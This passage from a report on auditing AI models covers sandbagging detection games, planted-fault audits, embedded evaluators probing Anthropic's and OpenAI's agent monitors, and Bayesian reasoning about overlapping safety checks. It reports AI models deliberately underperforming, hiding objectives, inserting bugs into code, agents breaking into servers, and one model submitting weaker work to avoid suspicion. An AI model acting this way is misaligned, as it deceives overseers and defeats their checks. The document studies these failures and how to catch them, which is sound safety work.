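Without training access, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. With training access, they classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, but misclassified Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their confidence because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a sound model.

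The scores look worse than they are, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The game had only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't establish a detection rate and is more useful for showing how competent people went wrong.

Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model performing at full ability, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The auditors made the opposite error with Yew, a small, honest model padded to look like a large one. Yew behaved exactly like one of their reference models, which they knew to be sound, but they expected more from a model of its apparent size and read its ordinary failures as deliberate. Changing the prompt also raised the scores of sound models as much as those of sandbaggers, sometimes when the new prompt was a Bible verse.

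The deception probes were probably the best method available in the first phase. They gave Cedar clearly elevated scores across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But they also gave high scores for harmless habits in Baobab and Oak, such as double negatives, and Maple's scores looked too high because the auditors compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger and more varied set would have removed that false alarm. The auditors did not fully trust the probes, so they dismissed a correct warning about Cedar.

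### One correct demonstration

Training gave the clearest result of the game. The auditors repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single demonstration of another model solving a task correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been underperforming, which is how the auditors caught it. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, if it came from the task on which the model was underperforming.

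Demonstrations from other tasks improved Cedar but not Oak, and the auditors cleared Oak partly for that reason. This is an important limitation of the method when applied to tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as open-ended research.

The method is also better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by ten points even though Baobab was not sandbagging, and the auditors still suspected it. On noughts and crosses, training brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way, so the model only had to repeat the winning moves.

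An evaluator measuring what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. If training raises the model's score, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability, whatever the reason for the lower one. The evaluator must be able to train the model but does not need to understand its activations. A supplier could allow this training without handing over the weights.

Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers may be easier to restore than natural ones. A model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might perform well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards.

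### A clinical audit through queries alone

The best result for outside testing comes from a study of much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large trial of stroke patients to predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, such as older people with a particular symptom. In others, a known risk factor appeared to protect patients, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age or blood pressure.

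GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only invent patients and see the model's predictions for them. The researchers had fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, or 96% (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional program the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so the task did not require a language model. The comparison favours the program, which had a list of the established risk factors, though Astra's instructions also helped it by naming the three kinds of problem to report.

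Astra's other reports were less reliable. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test, which required the problem to be large enough on average across patients. Most of these described something real but small, or something that affected only some patients. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program could not find the reported problem at all. Astra also reported more problems on sound models (an average of 17.3 per run) than on flawed ones (10.0).

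A reader could cope with this in flawed models, because Astra put the planted flaw at the top of its list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But on sound models, it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs, and the top problem was often one that the program could not find. A long list of findings is therefore poor evidence that a model is faulty. The findings are easy to check here, because each claim is specific enough for a program to test with further queries.

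Access to the weights barely improved Astra's descriptions of two sound neural networks. The descriptions reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the networks' predictions with queries alone and 95.1% with the weights. Liu and Yang did not try weight access on any other network or task, so they did not test whether it would have helped Astra find the flaw it missed.

### Anthropic's audits of its own planted faults

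A developer can run this kind of test on the auditing process it uses for real releases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company had done so four times by April 2026. In the latest exercise, the audit missed a model that puts bugs into code, but only under conditions that the audit did not create.

Anthropic adds that its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and that its checks on training data flagged the data used to make the model. This fits the theoretical case for monitoring. But the behaviour would not have appeared in the company's use of its models at the time either, so the monitor would have had nothing to detect until that use changed, perhaps just through the addition of a new tool.

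The earlier exercises had mixed results, although the company says that its audits succeeded in all of them. In one, three of four teams of human investigators found the fault in a small model that the developers had deliberately made hard to audit, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified three openly hostile models and cleared two sound ones. An automated auditor working alone on ten models with odd behaviours found only seven. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which Anthropic says could be mistaken for ordinary weakness. The UK auditors had the same difficulty with Cedar.

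In another study, the auditors found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four faulty models, but they also found some in the four baseline models. Without the baseline, they would still have reported the behaviour, but they could not have said how much of it the planted fault caused.

Anthropic says its audits do better on broad faults because a model that misbehaves in many situations gives the auditors many chances to see it. A model with a narrow fault behaves well on nearly every input, even a hostile one, so passing an audit is weak evidence that the model has no such fault. The company therefore relies more on monitoring and trial use inside the company for narrow faults. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found a similar pattern. Outside audits missed a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, and caught it only modestly more often when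 they did.

### Why outside testing succeeded in one game and failed in another

The range of possible inputs explains much of the difference. The clinical model takes 25 numbers, and a program can vary each of them in turn. The groups of patients with underestimated risk made up 6% to 13% of those in the training data, so about 50 patients drawn at random from similar data would probably include at least one such patient. A language model accepts any text, and an auditor cannot systematically vary everything a user might write. The clinical audit's success is therefore much better evidence about credit scores and other models with a short list of inputs than about the firm's assistant.

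Detection also depends on the kind of fault. Haiku could recognise flattery from ordinary answers because it was visible in the text. With sandbagging, a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better, so the auditor has to compare the answer with the model's true ability. This is why training the model helped when reading its transcripts did not.

Concealment made both outside testing and internal inspection harder. Across all the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models in *AuditBench* and in 22.2% on the hardest. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group. The two groups differ both in how well the models conceal their behaviour and in how they learned it, so the drop can't be attributed to concealment alone. In the UK game, the auditors had done much better in a 40-hour trial run with simpler models. They caught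 one of the two sandbaggers, had moderate suspicions about the other and accused none of the sound models.

The auditors also differed in ability. Astra is a far stronger model than Haiku, so a weak result from Haiku is little evidence of what Astra would find. The information auditors receive can matter as much as their skill. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested automated audits of coding assistants and found that the results can change with the auditor's background material, such as earlier transcripts. Two firms could therefore run the same auditing program on the same model and reach different conclusions.

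Sheshadri and colleagues varied concealment but kept the behaviours, the ways of planting them and the investigator the same. They found that stronger concealment made the audits harder. None of the games varied the range of possible inputs in this way, so they cannot show which factor matters most. But they rule out a simple ranking of inside over outside methods. Black-box tools performed best in *AuditBench*, while in the UK game the probes did better than reading transcripts, and training did better than either.

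### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Developers rarely plant faults on purpose, so these results are useful to a buyer only if planted faults behave like accidental ones. Many planted faults are probably easier to find, because researchers usually create them by training a finished model on a small amount of material about one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training changed a small, readable part of the model's internal representations. A fault that arose gradually from many kinds of training data might be spread more widely through the model.

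*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that what interpretability tools find in such models depends strongly on how the models were trained, and that tests on narrowly trained models tend to make the tools look better than they are. This is a reason to doubt the optimistic results but not the pessimistic ones, because a tool that fails on an unusually easy fault will probably do no better on a natural one.

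The best outside tool in *AuditBench* may have benefited in a similar way. Raw text completion found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned it from documents. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for the models that had learned it from conversations. The tool gives the model a text to continue, and a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may well continue with something similar, whereas a model with a natural fault would not have been trained on such documents.

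*How to train your model organism* (2026) looked for signs of realism that might predict how easily auditors find a fault. It tested 163 models with planted biases about gender or race in clinical settings. Among the models with a gender bias, the J-lens revealed less in those that had kept more of the original model's quality in conversation, with a correlation of −0.40. This is worrying, because a model on sale has presumably kept its quality. Among the models with a race bias, however, the J-lens revealed more in those with higher accuracy on clinical tasks. No single measure of realism seems enough to predict how hard a fault will be to find.

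Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The team that built Cedar and Oak chose tests it hoped would defeat the auditors, whereas nobody designs accidental training faults to evade detection. The two models also underperformed without having to work out when to do so. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might have to think about it first, and someone reading its written reasoning could notice. The games are therefore better evidence about sabotage by a determined developer than about the accidents most buyers should expect.

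According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether improvements measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The paper also scores tools by whether they help one model predict another's behaviour. These predictions can be checked without planting anything, so this is a promising way to test the tools on natural faults.

At least one case involves misalignment that nobody planted. After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has more access to its models than any outside auditor and had practised on planted faults. A single miss doesn't establish a detection rate, but it shows that success in earlier exercises didn't guarantee success in a real audit.

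The fault in the firm's assistant does not closely resemble any of the planted ones, because nobody concealed it and a single long e-mail thread reveals it. Yet an investigator like Haiku would probably miss it, because it could write only 25,000 tokens in a whole investigation. If a long thread took 5,000 tokens, five would use up the limit. An auditor with a folder of the firm's real e-mails could use those instead of writing threads.

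Developers could make future auditing games more realistic by using real faults from their own models. When a company discovers a serious fault after release, it could give auditors the unrepaired model mixed with repaired versions and see who finds the fault. The auditors must not have heard about the fault, which also rules out any language model trained on news reports about it.

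## Case reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

Outsiders usually have to work at the company to study a real fault, because only the developer has the unrepaired model and the records of what it did. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors have long worked on site, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, but AI companies only began to allow it in 2026.

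### What evaluators can examine on site

An evaluator inside the company can combine outside-the-box access, such as training records and documents, with logs of the work the model does for the company's staff. The evaluator can also ask engineers why they set a monitor's threshold where they did.

Live safeguards are especially hard to examine from outside. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for remote evaluators, but they would struggle to check that it matched the original, which changes whenever the company gives its models new tools or permissions. Evaluators can also learn things from staff that no single record contains. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI who spoke both to the team that first saw the agents' messages and to the leaders handling the damaged server might have connected the messages to the server.

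Working on the company's own machines is also safer than sending access credentials over the internet. METR reports on its *Updates* page that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models, though it believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

Inspecting a company is different from inspecting a model's internals. An evaluator could spend months reading logs and interviewing engineers without looking at the model's activations, and might miss a hidden objective that had not yet affected the model's work. A researcher with remote white-box access might find that objective but would not learn that somebody had switched off a monitor.

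### Anthropic's monitors in March

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access helped the researcher find it.

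Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version, according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised METR's account. METR said that some weaknesses had since been fixed and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without the full report. The exercise also produced recordings of agents making covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to test later monitors.

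METR discussed some of the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, but it warned that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Two exercises at OpenAI in July and August

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and requested a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first set.

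The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure, so they could read what the agents had written but could not rerun a situation with one detail changed to see whether the agents would act differently. Their account of what the agents did is therefore more reliable than any explanation of why the agents did it.

The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. A person can check the examples an agent finds, but it is hard to check whether the agent missed any, so the investigation is better evidence that something happened than that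 it didn't.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and their company-issued devices never left the building. They too found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

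OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently, so a reader cannot tell from the summary whether anything is missing. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so they did not assess the system that OpenAI described in October.

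In both monitoring exercises, one or two people found weaknesses within three weeks that the companies had missed. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders in, but it is of little help in estimating how many weaknesses remain.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic in October

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

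Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

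These terms are much better than those METR had accepted before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the public never sees blocked reviews, so a favourable published review is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked it.

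Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on the lowest tier's terms. A buyer who reads that an independent evaluator has examined Anthropic therefore needs to know the evaluator's tier.

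### What METR published in November

On 5 November, METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work is separate from the embedded arrangement made in October and began well before it. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report from that arrangement, so these two reports are the best available guide to what similar access can produce.

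The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the scores. Some of the benchmarked models were unreleased, so a tester with access only to the public products could not have measured them.

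Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

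The difference matters because a doubled pace of progress is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but it made the models look further from the threshold than the private figures did.

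Readers must largely take METR's word for its conclusions because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

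That is a reasonable argument, but the redactions are a serious limitation here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reports. The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, so later reports may have fewer gaps.

### OpenAI's four assessors

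On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a broader review of monitoring is not yet agreed |
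| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main task is inspecting a model's internal mechanisms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of inspection, in which Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A tester with access only to the model's interface could try to provoke the behaviour, but would have no records of training or internal use.

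OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He considers checking this the main purpose of such evaluators.

### When an employee's statement can be published

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. If the logs are missing but OpenAI attests to the engineer's account, Apollo can still report the outage, though the evidence is then partly a vendor attestation. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot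 publish what the engineer said.

Such a rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But OpenAI has more reason to confirm reassuring statements than embarrassing ones, so the staff evidence that reaches the public may be too favourable. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

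OpenAI also influences which employees speak to Apollo by approving a list of staff in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

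Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes that. Either way, other employees could reasonably conclude that speaking to an assessor is risky.

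### Capacity and independence

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

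A rough calculation supports him. If six people each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 60 working days (invented figures), they would read 18,000. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 6,000 transcripts, but only about a 2% chance if it occurs in 1 in a million. They would also have no time for anything else. Evaluators can do better by following leads from staff and incident reports, so restrictions on conversations with staff matter a great deal for a small team.

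The companies also choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. A non-profit that takes no fee is still not fully independent, because it depends on the company's goodwill for access. Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled.

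### Proposals for better terms

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover at least how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and model alignment. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to give a reason. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

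The company would make a senior employee accountable for responding to the findings and would publish its plans for each recommendation. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if other measures failed. Anthropic's October terms come closest to these proposals on access and publication, while Apollo and Transluce work at OpenAI for fixed periods. A continuous assessment would also let evaluators test fixes, and METR and Redwood have not tested any for the weaknesses they found at OpenAI.

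Companies have legitimate worries about such access. Evaluators may learn trade secrets by accident and later work for a competitor, so the paper suggests a waiting period like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. An evaluator's records could also end up in court. A US judge, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid the legal and reputational risks of access by keeping evaluators out.

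## Combining the controls, with and without internal inspection

A buyer whose supplier doesn't allow internal inspection has only the four external controls, and has to decide what their combined results show.

### What each control can reveal

The table compares the controls across six risks. Internal inspection here means any use of white-box access, including further training of the model. It doesn't include reading the developer's records or interviewing its staff, which require outside-the-box access.

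| Risk | Output monitoring | Vendor attestation | Red teaming | Risk tiering | Internal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, once it has happened | If the supplier found it and admits it | Yes, if testers try similar inputs | No | Seldom needed |
| Rare trigger | Only after it fires | If the supplier knows about it | If testers think of it or get lucky | No | Sometimes |
| Hidden objective | Only as a pattern across many outputs | Clues in the training data | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
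| Concealed capability | Only if the model uses it | If the supplier tested for it | Unreliably | No, and a tier based on test scores may be too low | Sometimes, and best by training the model |
| Training history | No | Yes, if the supplier is candid | No | Training compute only | Traces at most |
| Model substitution | Possibly, from a change in the answers | Yes, with a signed hash or a proof | Possibly, from repeated questions | No | Yes, if the inspector sees the weights in use |

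Of the four external controls, only red teaming and monitoring involve observing the system. An attestation passes on evidence that someone else gathered, and a risk tier determines how much evidence anyone has to gather. If a firm holds a clean red-team report and a system card that quotes it, both documents are reporting the same favourable result.

Attestations are the best external source on training history. An inspector might find that an exam-marking model penalises essays about a certain town, but the weights don't record who chose the training essays or why.

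A clean red-team result may also depend on the supplier's filters. Casper and colleagues note that testers with black-box access cannot study those filters separately from the model. If only a filter stopped the firm's assistant from revealing a dangerous skill, the result may no longer hold once the supplier changes that filter.

To find faults with rare triggers, Casper and colleagues favour attacks on the model's internal representations. The tester adjusts the activations until the model misbehaves, and so doesn't have to guess the trigger, such as a client's name or a long pasted thread. In several studies of image models, models that resisted these attacks also tended to resist ordinary ones. The method is less mature for language models. A tester could also push the activations into a state that no real input produces, and wrongly conclude that a sound model is faulty.

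### The chance of a fault after two clean results

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden fault. If the fault exists, red teaming has a 60% chance of finding it and a month of monitoring has a 50% chance. Neither ever reports a fault that isn't there. These numbers are invented, since measured detection rates range from about 22% to 96% depending on the method, the model and the fault. The 60% and 50% apply to the whole exercise, not to a single answer. A monitor that flags only half of the faulty answers will still almost certainly catch a fault that produces 10,000 of them a month.

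Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after every check has come back clean:

P(fault | clean results) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

Here p is the chance, before any checks, that the system has a fault, m is the chance that all the checks miss a fault that is there, and s is the chance that a sound system passes all of them. If there are no false alarms, s is 1.

If 100 of 1,000 assistants like the firm's are faulty, red teaming finds 60 of them and misses 40. If monitoring catches the faults that red teaming missed as often as it catches others, it finds 20 of those 40. The remaining 20 are among the 920 assistants that pass both checks, so 2.2% of the assistants that pass are faulty.

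Monitoring may be much less useful than that. If it catches only faults that red teaming also catches, 40 of the 940 assistants that pass are faulty, or 4.3%. If neither control can detect the fault, the rates of 60% and 50% do not apply, because they came from other kinds of fault. All 1,000 assistants then pass, and the chance that any one of them is faulty stays at 10%.

Now add an inspection that would find 40% of faults, whichever ones the other controls had missed.

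| How the misses are related | Faulty assistants that pass both controls | Chance of a fault after two clean results | Chance after a clean inspection as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and monitoring miss faults independently | 20 of 100 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Monitoring catches only what red teaming catches | 40 of 100 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Neither can see the fault | 100 of 100 | 10% | 6.3% |

The same inspection lowers the chance of a fault by less than one percentage point when the outside controls work well and by almost four when they cannot detect the fault. Inspection is therefore most valuable for hidden objectives and other faults that leave little trace in the outputs. Even for these faults, it is far from enough, because a 6.3% chance of a serious fault would still be alarming in a hospital.

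In the formula, any new check with an independent 40% detection rate helps as much as internal inspection with the same rate. Inspection may still be worth adding because it could catch problems the other controls miss, but that needs evidence for each instrument. A probe that reads activations only on the red team's prompts could easily miss the same trigger the red team missed.

Overlap also matters when a firm chooses between outside checks. Even a highly skilled second red team adds nothing if it finds only the same 60 faults as the first. A monitor that caught all 40 faults missed by red teaming would leave none undetected. The long-thread fault in the firm's assistant is close to this ideal case, while the purchasing assistant's bias is close to the worst case because neither control would recognise it in a single recommendation.

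### What false alarms change

False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If red teaming and monitoring each wrongly flag 10% of sound assistants, independently of each other, 729 of the 900 sound ones pass both. The 20 faulty ones that also pass are then 2.7% of all the assistants that pass, instead of the 2.2% they would be without false alarms.

The effect on the reliability of alarms is much larger. Red teaming now flags 60 faulty assistants and 90 sound ones, so only 40% of its alarms are correct.

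Inspection is harder because it comes last, when few faulty assistants remain. Suppose the other two controls raise no false alarms and miss faults independently, and that inspection wrongly flags 10% of sound assistants. Of the 920 assistants that reach it, inspection flags 8 faulty ones and 90 sound ones. A flagged assistant therefore has about an 8% chance of being faulty, slightly lower than the 10% the firm started with. It would make more sense to retest all 98 in a different way than to reject them and lose 90 sound assistants.

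An inspection that flagged 40% of sound assistants as well as 40% of faulty ones would leave the 2.2% exactly where it was.

Under the presumption of compliance that Cen and Alur describe, the auditor deliberately lets some weak signs of a fault pass. This protects suppliers from false alarms but makes a clean audit less informative.

### Evidence that fails together

Adding more evidence makes overlap harder to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that people who treat related findings as independent will be overconfident even if each finding is correct. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

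Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the prior chance of scheming is 10% and each study would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies were independent, ten clean results would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the studies could detect scheming. The chance of scheming after ten clean results is then about 2.2%, roughly 200 times higher. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so an eleventh study based on it would hardly help.

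Checking the studies in pairs may not reveal the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group can be related even when no two of its members are. Suppose three checks each miss half of all faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. If the third check misses every fault that the other two both miss, all three miss a quarter of faults, instead of the eighth expected if the whole group were independent.

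Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, about AI systems that do safety research. Their argument also applies to ordinary controls, because developers already use language models to attack, grade and monitor other models, and models with the same training may well miss the same things.

Anthropic looked for one version of this problem in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, because other Claude models had graded much of the evidence. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without relying on the models' scores, for example by random sampling. They found few important misses and no sign that the models had deliberately tampered with scores. This is a sensible check for blind spots that the models share with one another, but it can't find those they also share with the researchers.

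Safety engineers can track such links with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that connects each finding to the assumptions behind it, so that doubt about one assumption lowers confidence in every finding that depends on it. It is hard to know which assumptions to include.

### How safety cases use several lines of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview takes roughly this form. It argues that the model can cause serious harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. The evidence that an attempt is unlikely comes from the alignment audit, trial use inside the company, checks on training data, experience with earlier models and tests of how well the model can act in secret. The evidence that an attempt would probably fail comes mainly from monitoring and security.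 Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent".

The report then considers six routes to harm, such as planting weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, and rates the factors that make each one unlikely. Its summary rates no factor higher than "moderate", yet Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is very low. The ratings and the conclusion can be consistent, because safeguards can be stronger in combination. Three safeguards that each stop 70% of attempts would together let through only 2.7% if they failed independently, but 30% if they always failed on the same attempts.

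Both halves of Anthropic's argument rest on the assumption that Mythos Preview is not very good at acting covertly. Anthropic believes the model would have struggled to hide a dangerous goal throughout the audit, and it expects its monitors to catch misconduct for much the same reason. If the model is better at hiding than the company thinks, both halves are weaker.

The evidence for that assumption comes from tests in which the model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview usually failed, though it sometimes succeeded even while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had managed. On two other tests of covert skill, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which surprised Anthropic. The company thinks it unlikely that the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging) but could not rule it out. Anthropic also found one transcript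 from a different test in which the model deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. The conclusion that the model can't hide well therefore rests partly on tests that a model good at hiding could have failed on purpose.

This question concerns the assessment's reliability, meaning how likely it is to give the right verdict. For a clean verdict, what matters is m, the chance that the assessment would have come out clean even if the model were dangerous. Anthropic addresses this by listing the possible reasons for a clean result: the model has no dangerous tendencies, it hid them, or the tests never brought them out. Anthropic's February risk report had already treated the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment as separate and needing its own evidence. That is good practice because a reader may otherwise take a clean result as proof that the tests work.

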